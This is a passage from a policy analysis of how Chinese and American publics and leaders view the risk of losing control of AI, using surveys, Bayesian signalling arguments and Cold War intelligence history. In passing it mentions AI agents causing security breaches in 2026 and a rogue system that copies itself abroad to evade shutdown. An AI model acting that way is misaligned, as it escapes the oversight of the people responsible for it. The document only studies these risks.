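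Americans clearly preferred proposals that put safety ahead of innovation. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the effect was small and could be due to chance (p = 0.072, above the usual 0.05 threshold). Both publics want rules, and Americans seem more willing to accept slower innovation to get them. Neither result directly measures fear of losing control, since the proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare.

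### Chinese students and American polls

Corvino and Li's April 2024 survey of students at Tsinghua and Peking universities is still useful because they translated many of the questions from Western polls to compare the answers. Most of the students were optimistic about AI in general, but Corvino and Li also asked about particular dangers. The American figures in the table come mostly from 2023 polls of adults.

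| Question | Chinese students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause human extinction | 17% agree | 44% call it very or somewhat likely |
| Pause large-scale AI for at least six months | 35% for, 43% against | 51% to 61% for, 19% to 25% against |
| AI will become more intelligent than people | 50% agree | 67% call it at least moderately likely |
| Worried about AI in daily life | 31% | At most 28% |
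| Government should regulate AI | 85% | 70% |
| Rank of AI among possible causes of extinction | Last | Last |

The Chinese students ranked AI below nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and natural disasters as a cause of human extinction. Americans also put AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them almost the same question, so the ranking is not proof of Chinese complacency. The students were also at least as worried about AI in daily life as American adults. The two groups differed widely only on the pause and on whether extinction is a real possibility.

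Even those differences may have more to do with students than with China. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while only about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement a year later. That 30-point gap is slightly larger than the 27-point gap between Chinese students and American adults on extinction. Some of the Chinese result probably reflects the confidence of young people at elite universities.

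The gap between Chinese and American support for a six-month AI pause does not seem to come from surveying students in China. When the Center for Long-Term AI, a Chinese research group, surveyed a broader Chinese sample, about 33% supported a pause in some form, close to the students' 35%.

Pollsters have since asked Americans about superintelligence by name. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so it had an interest in the result, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated it. There appears to be no equivalent Chinese figure. The nearest substitute is the students' answers on the pause, which are older and concern a much milder proposal.

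### How far survey problems could shift the gap

Comparisons between Chinese and American polls have at least four weaknesses. A rough calculation shows whether each could explain the gap in views of AI's benefits. The calculation assumes that 85% of Chinese people and 45% of Americans think AI has more benefits than drawbacks. These are the published lower and upper limits, respectively, so the gap between the samples is somewhat larger than 40 points.

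Online surveys in emerging economies tend to include too many young, urban and educated people, and Stanford HAI gives this warning about the Melbourne study. If a Chinese sample represented only the better-connected half of adults, and 60% of the other half saw more benefits than drawbacks, the national figure would be 72.5% and the gap with the United States 27.5 points. The gap would close completely only if the share in the other half were 5%. The Melbourne researchers also found that differences between countries remained after they allowed for age and education.

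People also differ in how readily they agree with any statement. Someone who agrees with everything would agree that AI makes them nervous, but fewer than half of Ipsos's Chinese respondents did, so at most half could have agreed automatically. If half did, 70% of the rest would still have to see more benefits than drawbacks to produce the total of 85%. The gap between the two countries would shrink, but it would still be 25 points even if no American agreed automatically.

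Chinese respondents may be cautious, too, because their government promotes AI as a source of growth. If a fifth of the favourable answers were insincere, the true figure would be 68% and the gap 23 points. Nearly half would have to be insincere to close the gap. The students had some reason for caution because they gave their WeChat accounts to receive payment. Yet they named surveillance as the AI danger that concerned them most, which is not the answer a frightened student in China would choose. Caution may have affected their support for regulation more. Corvino and Li knew of no Chinese survey that measured general support for government regulation, so it is hard to say how much of the 85% is specific to AI.

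Translation has little effect on a plain question about benefits, but it could decide the result of a question about loss of control. Corvino and Li translated "transformative AI" as the more familiar "frontier AI", and Jungherr and colleagues translated their questions from a German original. The usual Chinese word for loss of control can also describe a misbehaving chatbot. The wording of answers matters too. The students had to agree that AI would surpass people, whereas Americans were counted as believing this if they called it "moderately likely". This alone could account for much of the 17-point difference. Americans also gave lower estimates of extinction risk when Rethink Priorities asked about the next 10 or 50 years.

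The gap between the two countries on AI's benefits is real, though perhaps only half as large as it looks. The gap on loss of control could be anywhere from large to nonexistent. Comparing the national averages from January 2026 would first require testing whether people in each country use the answer scale in the same way. Jungherr and colleagues ran this test on their questions about military AI, and a single score covering all the military uses failed it.

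An optimistic survey answer may also conceal fear. The Asterisk essay argues that among people who lived through China's mass layoffs of the 1990s, it can be impossible for outsiders to tell optimism from fear. A worker might welcome AI because she is afraid of what will happen to those who do not learn to use it.

### Whether public opinion reaches the leaders

In the summer of 2026, Xi warned about AI while Trump played it down, the opposite of what public opinion in their countries would suggest. Xi's warnings did not follow any visible public demand, although Chinese people may fear runaway AI more than survey questions about its benefits can show.

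American majorities have favoured caution on AI since at least 2023, but Congress has still passed no binding federal AI safety law. Lundgren and Tallberg judge that, of the approaches they examined, the American one is least consistent with public preferences, even when they compare it with what Americans want. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of Americans expected federal AI regulation not to go far enough and 27% expected it to go too far.

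Several things may explain why these opinions have had little effect. Americans do not seem to hold them very strongly, since 72% told Rethink Priorities that they worried about AI little or not at all in daily life. Only 31% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, so many people who want rules may not expect good ones. The people closest to power are also less cautious. Lundgren and Tallberg found that, across the seven countries they surveyed, respondents with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs gave safety less priority over innovation than other respondents did.

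Elections are the obvious way for American opinion to reach the government. The Congress elected in November 2026 is more worried about AI than the outgoing one, but that is fairly weak evidence that people were voting about AI, because they were choosing between parties on many issues.

Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, and censorship distorts what they and everyone else can learn about public opinion. An article quoted by the blog New Savanna (2026) reports that censors removed posts about crashes involving self-driving vehicles, and that state media compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. The article also reports that the government has begun to address AI's effects on jobs and mental health more directly. Public complaints may therefore reach Chinese leaders when they concern everyday harms that could cause unrest, but if a laboratory lost control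 of an experimental system, the public would have nothing to complain about until it was too late.

Chinese respondents preferred government rules to company rules and national rules to international ones, which is fairly close to how China regulates AI now. State media help form the opinions that pollsters measure, so this agreement does not show that the government followed public opinion.

More public fear of AI would not necessarily push leaders towards restraint. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw greater risks in AI to oppose its military use, but those people supported it more. The researchers suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity, which resembles the reasoning of a state that races out of fear. The pattern could also arise if some respondents tended to agree with every statement, since that would raise their scores for both perceived risk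 and support.

Public backing for an agreement between the two governments would also be limited because neither public clearly prefers international regulation of AI. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey of seven countries, Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, while respondents in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international regulation. Across the seven countries, support for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare, so leaders might find it easier to win public support for an agreement on weapons than for one on civilian research.

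## Explanations for the difference in perceived risk

The Chinese public has been far more optimistic about AI than the American public since at least 2022, and that gap has hardly changed. But the two countries' leaders reversed their public positions on loss of control within about two years. A slow-changing factor such as culture might explain the gap in public opinion, but it could not explain the leaders' reversal.

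### Distance from the strongest models

Chinese developers may worry less about losing control because their models are further from the frontier. People who build and test the strongest models see them misbehave first, so they should worry first. Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, interviewed Chinese engineers and safety specialists, who said they knew about the existential risks but regarded loss of control as an American problem for now and cared more about catching up. Xu Zhijun, the rotating chairman of Huawei, told journalists that Chinese AI might not yet be powerful enough to create the dangers that American companies fear. If this explanation is right, Chinese developers should become alarmed once their own models reach that level.

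Some facts already count against this explanation. Lin notes that agents from leading Chinese laboratories, as well as American ones, caused security breaches in the summer of 2026. Huang Tiejun wrote about self-improving machines in 2015, when no laboratory had one.

People can also worry about AI before they have access to the most advanced systems. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment tells Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Americans have always interpreted AI through the prospect of AGI, so every accident or solved mathematical problem makes them ask whether AGI is close. He says China's leaders look at the same events without that conclusion in mind. Jordan Schneider, founder of ChinaTalk, adds that science fiction deeply influenced the people building AI in the West. Some of them presumably chose the work because they already expected something extraordinary, so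 the alarm in American laboratories partly reflects who works there.

Being behind may also make developers complacent. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, tells Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American solutions to hard safety problems. That plan depends on the Americans finding solutions.

Still, the timing of official Chinese concern fits the distance-from-the-frontier explanation fairly well. Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 of the safety framework as a response to a year of advances, including reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, which summarises a New York Times article, says that Mythos worried Beijing, and that officials have since issued guidance on rogue agents and drafted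 a law requiring companies to stop their models from writing malicious code. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that the latest framework warns that AI may develop a self-accelerating trend. Mythos is an American model, so a government can learn from the strongest system without owning it.

### Doubts about language models

People who expect language models to stall have little reason to fear losing control of one. Many of the Chinese sceptics quoted by Fu expect roughly such a stall. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, quoted by Thompson, finds that Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine a sudden explosion of software. China has a strong robotics industry and too few advanced chips, and the United States has the reverse. Qian suspects that each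 country's vision follows from what it already has. People in a country short of chips would like to believe that chips will not be decisive, so Chinese doubts about language models may be convenient as well as sincere.

That doubt is fading among Chinese companies. Chorzempa points out that DeepSeek and Moonshot, two leading developers, name AGI as their goal, and that other firms talk to investors about self-improving AI. If doubt has kept Chinese developers calm, these firms should start to sound more worried than the rest.

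The timing is plausible for Chinese leaders too, since most of the sceptical remarks came before Xi's warnings. But it is hard to show that Xi changed his mind about language models, because he has not said what he expects from them. The American case suggests that no longer doubting AI's power is not enough to make a leader worry about the danger. Trump seemed to take that power much more seriously in September 2026 than his administration had a year earlier, but he still dismissed the danger.

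### Growth and jobs

The most popular explanation of Chinese public optimism about AI is economic. VietNamNet's *Vì sao người Trung Quốc lạc quan về AI* argues that over twenty years smartphones, mobile payments and online shopping brought many Chinese people goods, services and work they had lacked. Americans already had shops, credit cards and delivery companies, so the same inventions mostly added convenience. AI also threatens a smaller share of Chinese workers for now, because nearly 80% of American workers are in services, compared with about 46% in China, where roughly a fifth still farm. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, makes a similar argument about young people's job prospects.

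openDemocracy's *China’s AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* offers a less cheerful account, in which people embrace AI because property prices have collapsed, growth has slowed and they cannot afford to become obsolete. The two accounts predict different things. If optimism depended on current growth, it should have weakened along with the economy, but the share of Chinese respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025. People may remember growth long after it slows, so the economic account survives in a weaker form. Fear of being left behind fits at least as well.

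Neither account has much to do with runaway AI, because both are about income and work.

### Confidence in the state

Trust in government relates more directly to the question of control. The Bulgarian site Actualno, relaying a CNN report, cites figures from the consultancy Edelman showing that 86% of Chinese respondents trusted their government to do the right thing, compared with 39% of Americans. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CNN that Americans rely on whistleblowers because they think state supervision of companies is weak, while Chinese people expect the government to step in.

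Trust in the state may not fully explain the difference in perceived risk. *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) compared attitudes to traffic surveillance in China, Europe and the United States. Chinese participants thought AI-powered surveillance less risky and more acceptable than the others did, but the regions did not differ over conventional surveillance. If trust in the state were the only cause, Chinese participants should have been more relaxed about conventional surveillance too, so their ease seems to be partly about AI itself.

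Confidence in their own power plays the same role among Chinese officials as trust does among the public. Kuo's *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* describes how Beijing might imagine responding to a rogue AI, by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting whoever was responsible. In Minval Politika's Russian summary of the article, an interviewee asks how anyone could persuade the Party that something living in a computer is a threat when the authorities can cut off a whole city's electricity. This reasoning is weak because officials could not unplug a system they couldn't find, or one that had copied itself abroad.

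The Chinese state was no less powerful in 2026 than in 2024, so its confidence cannot explain why its warnings multiplied. But it may explain why Xi calls in his warnings for better monitoring and emergency response, which a confident state would expect to do well, rather than slower development. Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China* reports that the essay by the security minister, Chen Yixin, also put threats to social stability first and did not mention human extinction.

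### Cultural ideas about machines

*Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual cultural argument, which is that Buddhism and Shinto emphasise that people live alongside other beings and forces, so a machine can be one more part of nature. Western thought, in this argument, inherited a hierarchy with humans near the top, so a capable machine looks like an outsider that threatens their position. An expert at Concordia AI gave Kuo a Chinese version of this argument, citing the traditional idea of the "unity of heaven and humanity".

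The most relevant experimental work is *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 116 Chinese people, 127 European Americans and 105 African Americans. Each participant read about one imaginary AI, such as a system that manages a home or monitors endangered species, and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control what it did. The averages were 3.72 for Chinese participants, 4.08 for African Americans and 4.21 for European Americans. The groups differed more over whether people should feel a connection with the AI, which Chinese participants rated 3.81 and European Americans 2.61. About 76% of Chinese participants wanted their ideal AI to have autonomy, compared with 28% of European Americans.

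These results support the idea that the groups want different things from AI, but they are weak evidence about fear of losing control. Cultural group, age, gender, income and familiarity with AI together explained less than 7% of the variation in answers to the control question. The Chinese sample was younger, better off and more male. Chinese participants' average answer was still above the middle of the scale, so on average they did want control. No participants had to imagine a system that resisted being switched off.

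Other research casts doubt on a broad contrast between East and West. Yam and colleagues acknowledge that some studies find Asians more positive about machines and others find the opposite. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that Japanese, South Korean, American and German users saw a chatbot as less humanlike than Indonesian, Indian and Brazilian users did. Neither group included China. In a study by Folk, Wu and Heine, people of East Asian background were more open to befriending chatbots, and PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* reports that familiarity with chatbots did not fully account for this. But people who like chatbots can still fear a superintelligence.

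Chinese scientists are the clearest evidence against a purely cultural explanation. Logogram points out that Chinese researchers have also read the science fiction and the warnings of doom. A 2021 paper by Huang and six colleagues divided the risks of AGI into roughly the same categories that Western researchers use. Culture also cannot explain why Xi began to warn about loss of control in 2026, or why Washington's attitude changed after an election.

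### Whose warnings people hear

Two countries could have equally worried experts and still differ in how many warnings reach the public. American researchers can resign publicly, sign open letters and testify to Congress. In China, the Party sets the agenda without facing open criticism. Lin found that state media and nationalist commentators were the most vocal Chinese commentators on the September alarm, and that the Global Times, a Party-controlled newspaper, called Amodei's warnings part of a Cold War script. One software entrepreneur would talk to her only anonymously because the subject was sensitive.

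Chinese companies also publish less of the evidence that might cause alarm. According to NDTV, Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading AI firms reported results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026.

The Star's *Where are China’s AI doomers?* (2026) suggests that the way government and industry leaders talk about AI affects public attitudes in China and the United States. American technology executives have predicted that AI will cause mass job losses, while Chinese officials have mostly talked about how useful it is. Experts quoted in the Maxwell School's *Zhang Quoted in Christian Science Monitor Article on Americans’ Skepticism of AI* (2026) partly blame American scepticism on the lack of a clear public vision of AI's benefits.

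Censorship explains only part of the difference in perceived risk, since Chinese scientists were warning Chinese audiences about AI long before Xi did. The media probably amplify beliefs more than they create them. In China a single speech by Xi can make a subject safe to discuss, so official statements may change quickly and all at once. That would make Chinese opinion look more uniform than it is, whether the leadership is calm or worried.

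### Interest

A state that is behind has more to lose from a pause, as Roussel and colleagues showed with their race model, and it can easily see warnings about risk as an attempt to contain it. Su told The News International (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American firms because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Lin that Amodei's proposal looked hypocritical from China's perspective because he supports the export controls that are already slowing China down.

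Self-interest is a good explanation for which policies a government rejects, but not for why China's warnings grew while it was still behind in AI. If self-interest were decisive, China would become more receptive to a pause after taking the lead, and the United States, which leads now, would already be receptive. The heads of several American laboratories want a slowdown, but the president does not.

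### The split inside the United States

Trump and Amodei live in the same country and share its culture, media and position in the race with China, so none of these can explain why they disagree about AI. Access to the strongest models can explain part of the disagreement, because Amodei's staff test them every day. But officials who want that evidence can get it, and the administration has its own testing centre.

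Ordinary Americans' views of AI risk seem to depend partly on their general attitudes to danger. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 5,255 Americans into four groups by their views of AI's risks. People who worried more about AI also saw more danger in driving hazards. Ideology helped predict which group a person belonged to, but Asterisk describes fear of AI on the left, on the right and in between.

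Political leaders may worry less than other people about losing control of AI because they command the state. Trump's claim that a strong and smart president is the only protection anyone needs resembles the confidence Kuo found in Beijing, where officials expect to deal with a rogue AI by cutting the power. This explanation is speculative, but it would explain why leaders in two very different systems have been slower to worry than scientists in either. If it is right, we should expect Xi to keep worrying about how well the state supervises AI without coming to doubt whether any state can.

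### What evidence could change

Better evidence could close the part of the gap that comes from distance from the frontier or from doubts about language models, but perhaps not smoothly. Suppose that an American official puts the chance of losing control at 20% and a Chinese official puts it at 1%. Both then see a series of independent findings, each five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, their estimates change as follows:

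| Findings seen | American official | Chinese official | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| 1 | 56% | 5% | 51 |
| 2 | 86% | 20% | 66 |
| 3 | 97% | 56% | 41 |
| 4 | 99% | 86% | 13 |

The officials interpret every finding the same way, but the gap between their risk estimates more than triples before it closes. Reversing their nationalities would not change the result. A government that saw its rival ignore the first finding could easily conclude, wrongly, that no evidence would persuade the rival.

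Confidence in the state is harder to change because it affects how officials interpret findings. An official who thinks the authorities can always shut an AI system down may see a misbehaving agent in a foreign laboratory as proof of foreign carelessness. Only a failure of control at home, or in a system the official trusted, would count as evidence against that belief. Secrecy slows any change of view by hiding such failures.

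Cultural attitudes and memories of economic growth will probably last for decades. They matter most for public opinion, which has had little visible influence on either government's policy towards runaway AI. Self-interest could remain a cause of the difference for as long as the race lasts. A trailing state would have less reason to reject a pause if it caught up or if coming second became less harmful, and no finding about AI safety would bring about either change.

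## Judging whether a rival government believes what it says

Governments have reasons to misstate how much they fear losing control of AI. An unconcerned government may claim to be afraid so that its rival will pause, and a frightened one may hide its fear to get better terms in a negotiation or to look resolute in a crisis. Foreign analysts therefore cannot take alarmed or calm speeches at face value. They learn more by asking how likely a government that believed the opposite would be to behave the same way.

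### A ladder of evidence

Political scientists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, so an insincere government can make it as easily as a sincere one. A costly signal uses up resources that the government cannot get back, or limits what it can do later.

Speeches to foreigners are the weakest evidence that a government fears losing control of AI, since foreigners are the people a bluffing government wants to persuade. Speeches at home are slightly better evidence because officials may act on them, and texts that officials study internally are better still because they are not written for foreign readers. Money and staff devoted to the risk are harder to fake. Rules that slow a country's own developers are stronger evidence because the country loses ground to its rivals, and stopping a project is the strongest because it loses the most ground.

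Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, shows how much more an analyst can learn from a government's sacrifices than from its speeches. The analyst multiplies the odds that the government is sincere by the probability of seeing the evidence if it is sincere, divided by the probability of seeing it if it is not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the analyst starts at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. If a sincere government would give an alarmed speech with probability 0.8 and an insincere one with probability 0.6, hearing the speech changes the odds to 4 to 7, or 36%. If a sincere government would take a measure that requires a sacrifice with probability 0.5 and an insincere one with probability 0.1, seeing that measure instead changes the original odds to 15 to 7, or 68%.

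| Evidence | Probability if sincere | Probability if not | Belief if seen | Belief if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to foreigners | 0.8 | 0.6 | 36% | 18% |
| Speech at home | 0.6 | 0.4 | 39% | 22% |
| Internal study text | 0.5 | 0.25 | 46% | 22% |
| Money and staff | 0.6 | 0.2 | 56% | 18% |
| Rule that costs its own developers | 0.5 | 0.1 | 68% | 19% |
| Project stopped | 0.2 | 0.01 | 90% | 26% |

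Stopping an AI project is the strongest evidence that a government fears losing control, but continuing one does little to show that it isn't afraid, because even a frightened government would rarely stop while its rival kept racing.

Repetition can also mislead. Six independent speeches would raise the analyst's belief to 71%, slightly more than one costly rule would. But leaders' speeches tend to repeat an agreed line, so the sixth adds very little evidence beyond the first. For the same reason, the growing number of Chinese official documents that mention loss of control is weaker evidence than it looks.

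A burdensome action isn't enough to show concern either, if the government would have taken it anyway. Suppose a rule on AI models also helps with censorship, so that a government unconcerned about losing control would adopt it with probability 0.4. Seeing the rule then raises belief that the government is concerned to only 35%, less than the speech did.

This evidence is weak, and it becomes weaker if a government knows that its rival is relying on it. In the race model, a moderately worried state should pause if it thinks there is at least a 30% chance that its rival is equally worried. A single speech could raise an analyst's estimate from just below that figure to above it, so an unconcerned rival has good reason to make one. If unconcerned governments gave such speeches as often as worried ones, the speeches would not be evidence of worry.

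### Team B and Soviet beliefs about nuclear war

American analysts faced a similar problem when they tried to work out whether Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war. Leaders who thought so would be harder to deter. In 1976, the director of central intelligence gave the secret evidence to a panel called Team B, led by the historian Richard Pipes, which had twelve weeks to assess whether Soviet aims were more threatening than the official estimates suggested. In its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the panel judged that the Soviet leadership seemed to have concluded "that nuclear war could be fought and won".

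Team B accused the official analysts of mirror-imaging, or assuming that foreign leaders think like one's own. Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts assumed that Soviet leaders did too. Team B gave more weight to Soviet doctrine and to the scale of Soviet military programmes, including civil defence and the protection of command posts. But a government terrified of an American attack would also have had reason to protect its people and commanders, so even these expensive programmes were weaker evidence of Soviet beliefs than they looked.

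A Pentagon contractor interviewed former Soviet officers and officials as the Soviet Union was ending, and their accounts mostly contradict Team B. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) published the contractor's 1995 study. According to the interviews, a 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study found that the country could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. During an exercise in 1972, the leadership heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. A general who was there recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, trembled when asked to push a button and checked that it was only an exercise.

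The official Soviet position was still that the country could survive a nuclear war, but according to the interviews, nobody in the leadership believed it. An American spy who stole a genuine doctrinal text might therefore have misjudged what Soviet leaders believed. The secret staff studies and Brezhnev's reaction were much better evidence, but the US government could not see them.

Team B was partly right, since the Soviet Union did seek superiority in missiles. Until Brezhnev renounced preemption in 1980, it also kept the option of striking first if an American attack seemed imminent. The interviews also have limits, since the officers were recalling events many years later and may have wanted to appear sensible. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had commissioned the study, was not entirely persuaded by its claim that arms manufacturers had driven the Soviet build-up.

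The choice of panel probably influenced the result. Team B's report acknowledges that its members were selected because they took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The Senate Intelligence Committee later criticised the exercise for reflecting only one segment of opinion, and noted that garbled details had leaked to the press. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends Team B, arguing that mirror-imaging continues to distort American assessments of adversaries. That warning is sound, but mirror-imaging can cause analysts to miss a rival's fear as easily as its ambition.

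### The war scare of 1983

In November 1983, NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet leaders had been warning of war for months, and their spies abroad had orders to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. During the exercise, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Most military flights stopped for a week, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. The next year, the Soviet army did not lend its trucks for the harvest.

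These measures were costly, and American intelligence noticed many of them. Two official estimates in 1984 nevertheless concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of war, and treated their statements as propaganda. The analysts found a separate military or political purpose for each Soviet action. Team B had criticised earlier analysts for a similar habit of judging each weapons programme in isolation. Weak signs can add up to strong evidence when judged together. Five unrelated signs, each 1.5 times as likely if the fear is real as if it is not, raise the estimated probability that the fear is real from 30% to 76%, but an analyst who dismisses each sign because it has some innocent explanation stays at 30%.

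A presidential advisory board reviewed the 1983 Able Archer war scare in 1990, using hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published the board's report, which took twelve years to get declassified. The board had little doubt that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets. It thought American analysts had made a grave error in assuming that Soviet leaders knew, as Americans did, that the United States would not start a war.

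The finding is still disputed. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the 1984 estimate on the scare, blames hindsight and calls it a great exaggeration to claim that the world moved closer to war, according to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*. The board relied partly on information that analysts did not have in 1984, mainly from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain and escaped to the West in 1985. State Department historians consider the question unresolved and set out other explanations in the National Security Archive's *Editorial Note*. Some analysts thought Soviet leaders wanted Washington to see the measures and soften its policy. Others linked the measures to a power struggle in the Kremlin. Gordievsky never believed in the threat and suspected that the alarm might be an internal political ploy.

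President Reagan was undecided too. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his journal that Soviet leaders were so paranoid about being attacked that somebody should reassure them. Some months later, he asked his ambassador in Moscow whether they really feared the United States or whether it was only propaganda. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled in 1988 that Reagan had thought the Soviet leaders were either paranoid in ways that should not bother Americans or faking fear, which Americans should be even readier to ignore.

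### How leaders and intelligence services read intentions

In a 2013 study, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo tested whether governments pay most attention to costly signals. She used more than 30,000 documents on three cases: British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and American views of the Soviet Union under President Carter and in Reagan's second term. She studied how people reached their judgements, not whether the judgements were correct.

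Leaders relied heavily on personal impressions. Reagan held four summits with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and he cited their private conversations and Soviet concessions, such as the withdrawal from Afghanistan, as evidence that Gorbachev was sincere. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, and several of his colleagues gave great weight to what Adolf Hitler told them in private. Relying on personal impressions worked fairly well for Reagan but very badly for Chamberlain.

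Leaders also disagreed about which actions counted as evidence of Soviet intentions. In 1990 Caspar Weinberger, who had been Reagan's defence secretary, still thought that neither the withdrawal from Afghanistan nor Gorbachev's acceptance of a missile treaty on American terms proved that the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive aims. In the terms of Bayes' rule, he thought a hostile Soviet Union was about as likely to have done these things as a friendly one. An analyst who assumes this will learn almost nothing from such actions, however much the rival gives up by taking them.

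Intelligence services mostly counted weapons. American analysts sometimes reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to predict Soviet forces, then inferring intentions from those predictions.

Counting a rival's hardware and meeting its leader would both be poor ways to judge whether its government fears losing control of AI. An intelligence service that counts chips and data centres learns how fast the rival could move, but not whether its leaders are afraid. A president who meets the rival's leader can judge that leader's manner, but the leader can sincerely say that people must control AI while thinking mainly about censorship.

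Yarhi-Milo notes that sceptics tend to dismiss a reassuring action if the rival had selfish reasons for it. The analyst's task is easier with AI because the analyst is looking for a selfish reason. A government that fears losing control will restrain its laboratories for its own sake.

### The Chinese evidence in late 2026

Most of the public evidence about what China's government believes is weak. MIRI's list of encouraging statements consists largely of remarks to foreigners or at international meetings. Xi's warnings to Chinese scientists and the Politburo are somewhat stronger evidence, as is the government's safety framework, which officials seem to have written mainly for Chinese readers.

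China founded its AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in June 2025. A government that wanted only a seat at international meetings might have done the same, so an analyst would learn more from the institute's budget, staff and access to Chinese companies' models than from its existence.

China has few binding rules that slow its AI developers to reduce the risk of losing control. With the invented numbers in the table, an analyst who treated all the Chinese texts as one signal, as strong as the strongest text, would raise the estimated probability that Beijing believes what it says from 30% to 46%. The lack of a binding rule that slows developers would then lower the estimate to about 32%. If the analyst instead treated the foreign speeches, domestic speeches and study texts as three independent signals, the final estimate would be 49%. The public record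 alone should probably leave an open-minded analyst unsure.

In September, an American official told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese spy chief's article about runaway AI accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government. If the official had seen reports of what Chinese leaders say to one another, the remark is stronger evidence than public speeches. But the newspaper does not name the official or give the basis for the claim, and in a divided administration an official who favoured talks with China had a reason to describe Beijing as frightened. Such a motive would make the remark weaker evidence, but not worthless. After Able Archer, some American officials suspected that Britain was passing on reports of Soviet fear to soften Reagan's policy, but the 1990 board concluded that the fear was real.

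American officials have found evidence that groups linked to China are trying to steal or copy the most advanced American models. This does not show that China's warnings about losing control of AI are insincere. A state that was behind would want those models if it were unconcerned about the risk, but also if it were moderately worried and expected its rival to keep racing.

### What Beijing can infer from Washington

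Chinese analysts have the opposite problem, because American officials contradict one another in public. In September 2026, the president called the danger a hoax while parts of his administration were worried enough to support federal rules on releasing advanced models.

When an American president mocks the risk of losing control of AI while officials and companies plead for caution, an analyst in Beijing could mistake the disagreement for a performance. That would be mirror-imaging by someone used to a system in which one speech by the leader settles the official line. The disagreement is more likely to be real, because a government that wanted to fake fear would be unlikely to let its president ridicule the idea. The officials' warnings are therefore fairly good evidence of what they believe, but much weaker evidence of what their government will do.

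Trump's denial is also evidence of what he believes, but not proof, because a president who was privately worried might still play down the danger to protect investment or look strong. If a worried president would call the danger a hoax with probability 0.2 and an unworried one with probability 0.5, the denial would lower a 30% estimate that he is worried to about 15%. The later accord and task force should raise the estimate again, but only a little, since neither binds the companies.

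American analysts once misjudged the Soviet Union by assuming it was more unified than it was. According to the Soviet interviews, arms manufacturers pushed through more missiles than the armed forces had requested, and Americans read the result as a sign of aggressive intent. Chinese analysts could make the same mistake by treating the speed of private American AI companies as proof of a government plan to dominate.

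Beijing can be more confident that American leaders believe the United States must stay ahead of China. The president, the Speaker of the House, the treasury secretary and Anthropic's head of public policy all say so, though they disagree about how dangerous AI is. An American threat against a Chinese project would therefore be most believable if China seemed about to take the lead. A threat based only on the danger of an accident would be less believable, at least while Trump was president. Beijing also has little reason to assume that fear of AI would keep Washington to an agreement, because the official American view of the danger changed several times between 2024 and 2026.

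### What should change an analyst's mind

The 1990 board was more troubled by how the analysts had defended their conclusion than by the conclusion itself. The analysts had explained away the facts that did not fit and had not told the president what would follow if they were wrong. The board wanted future estimates to set out competing explanations and compare the risks of each. An analyst of AI policy could also write down in advance what each explanation predicts.

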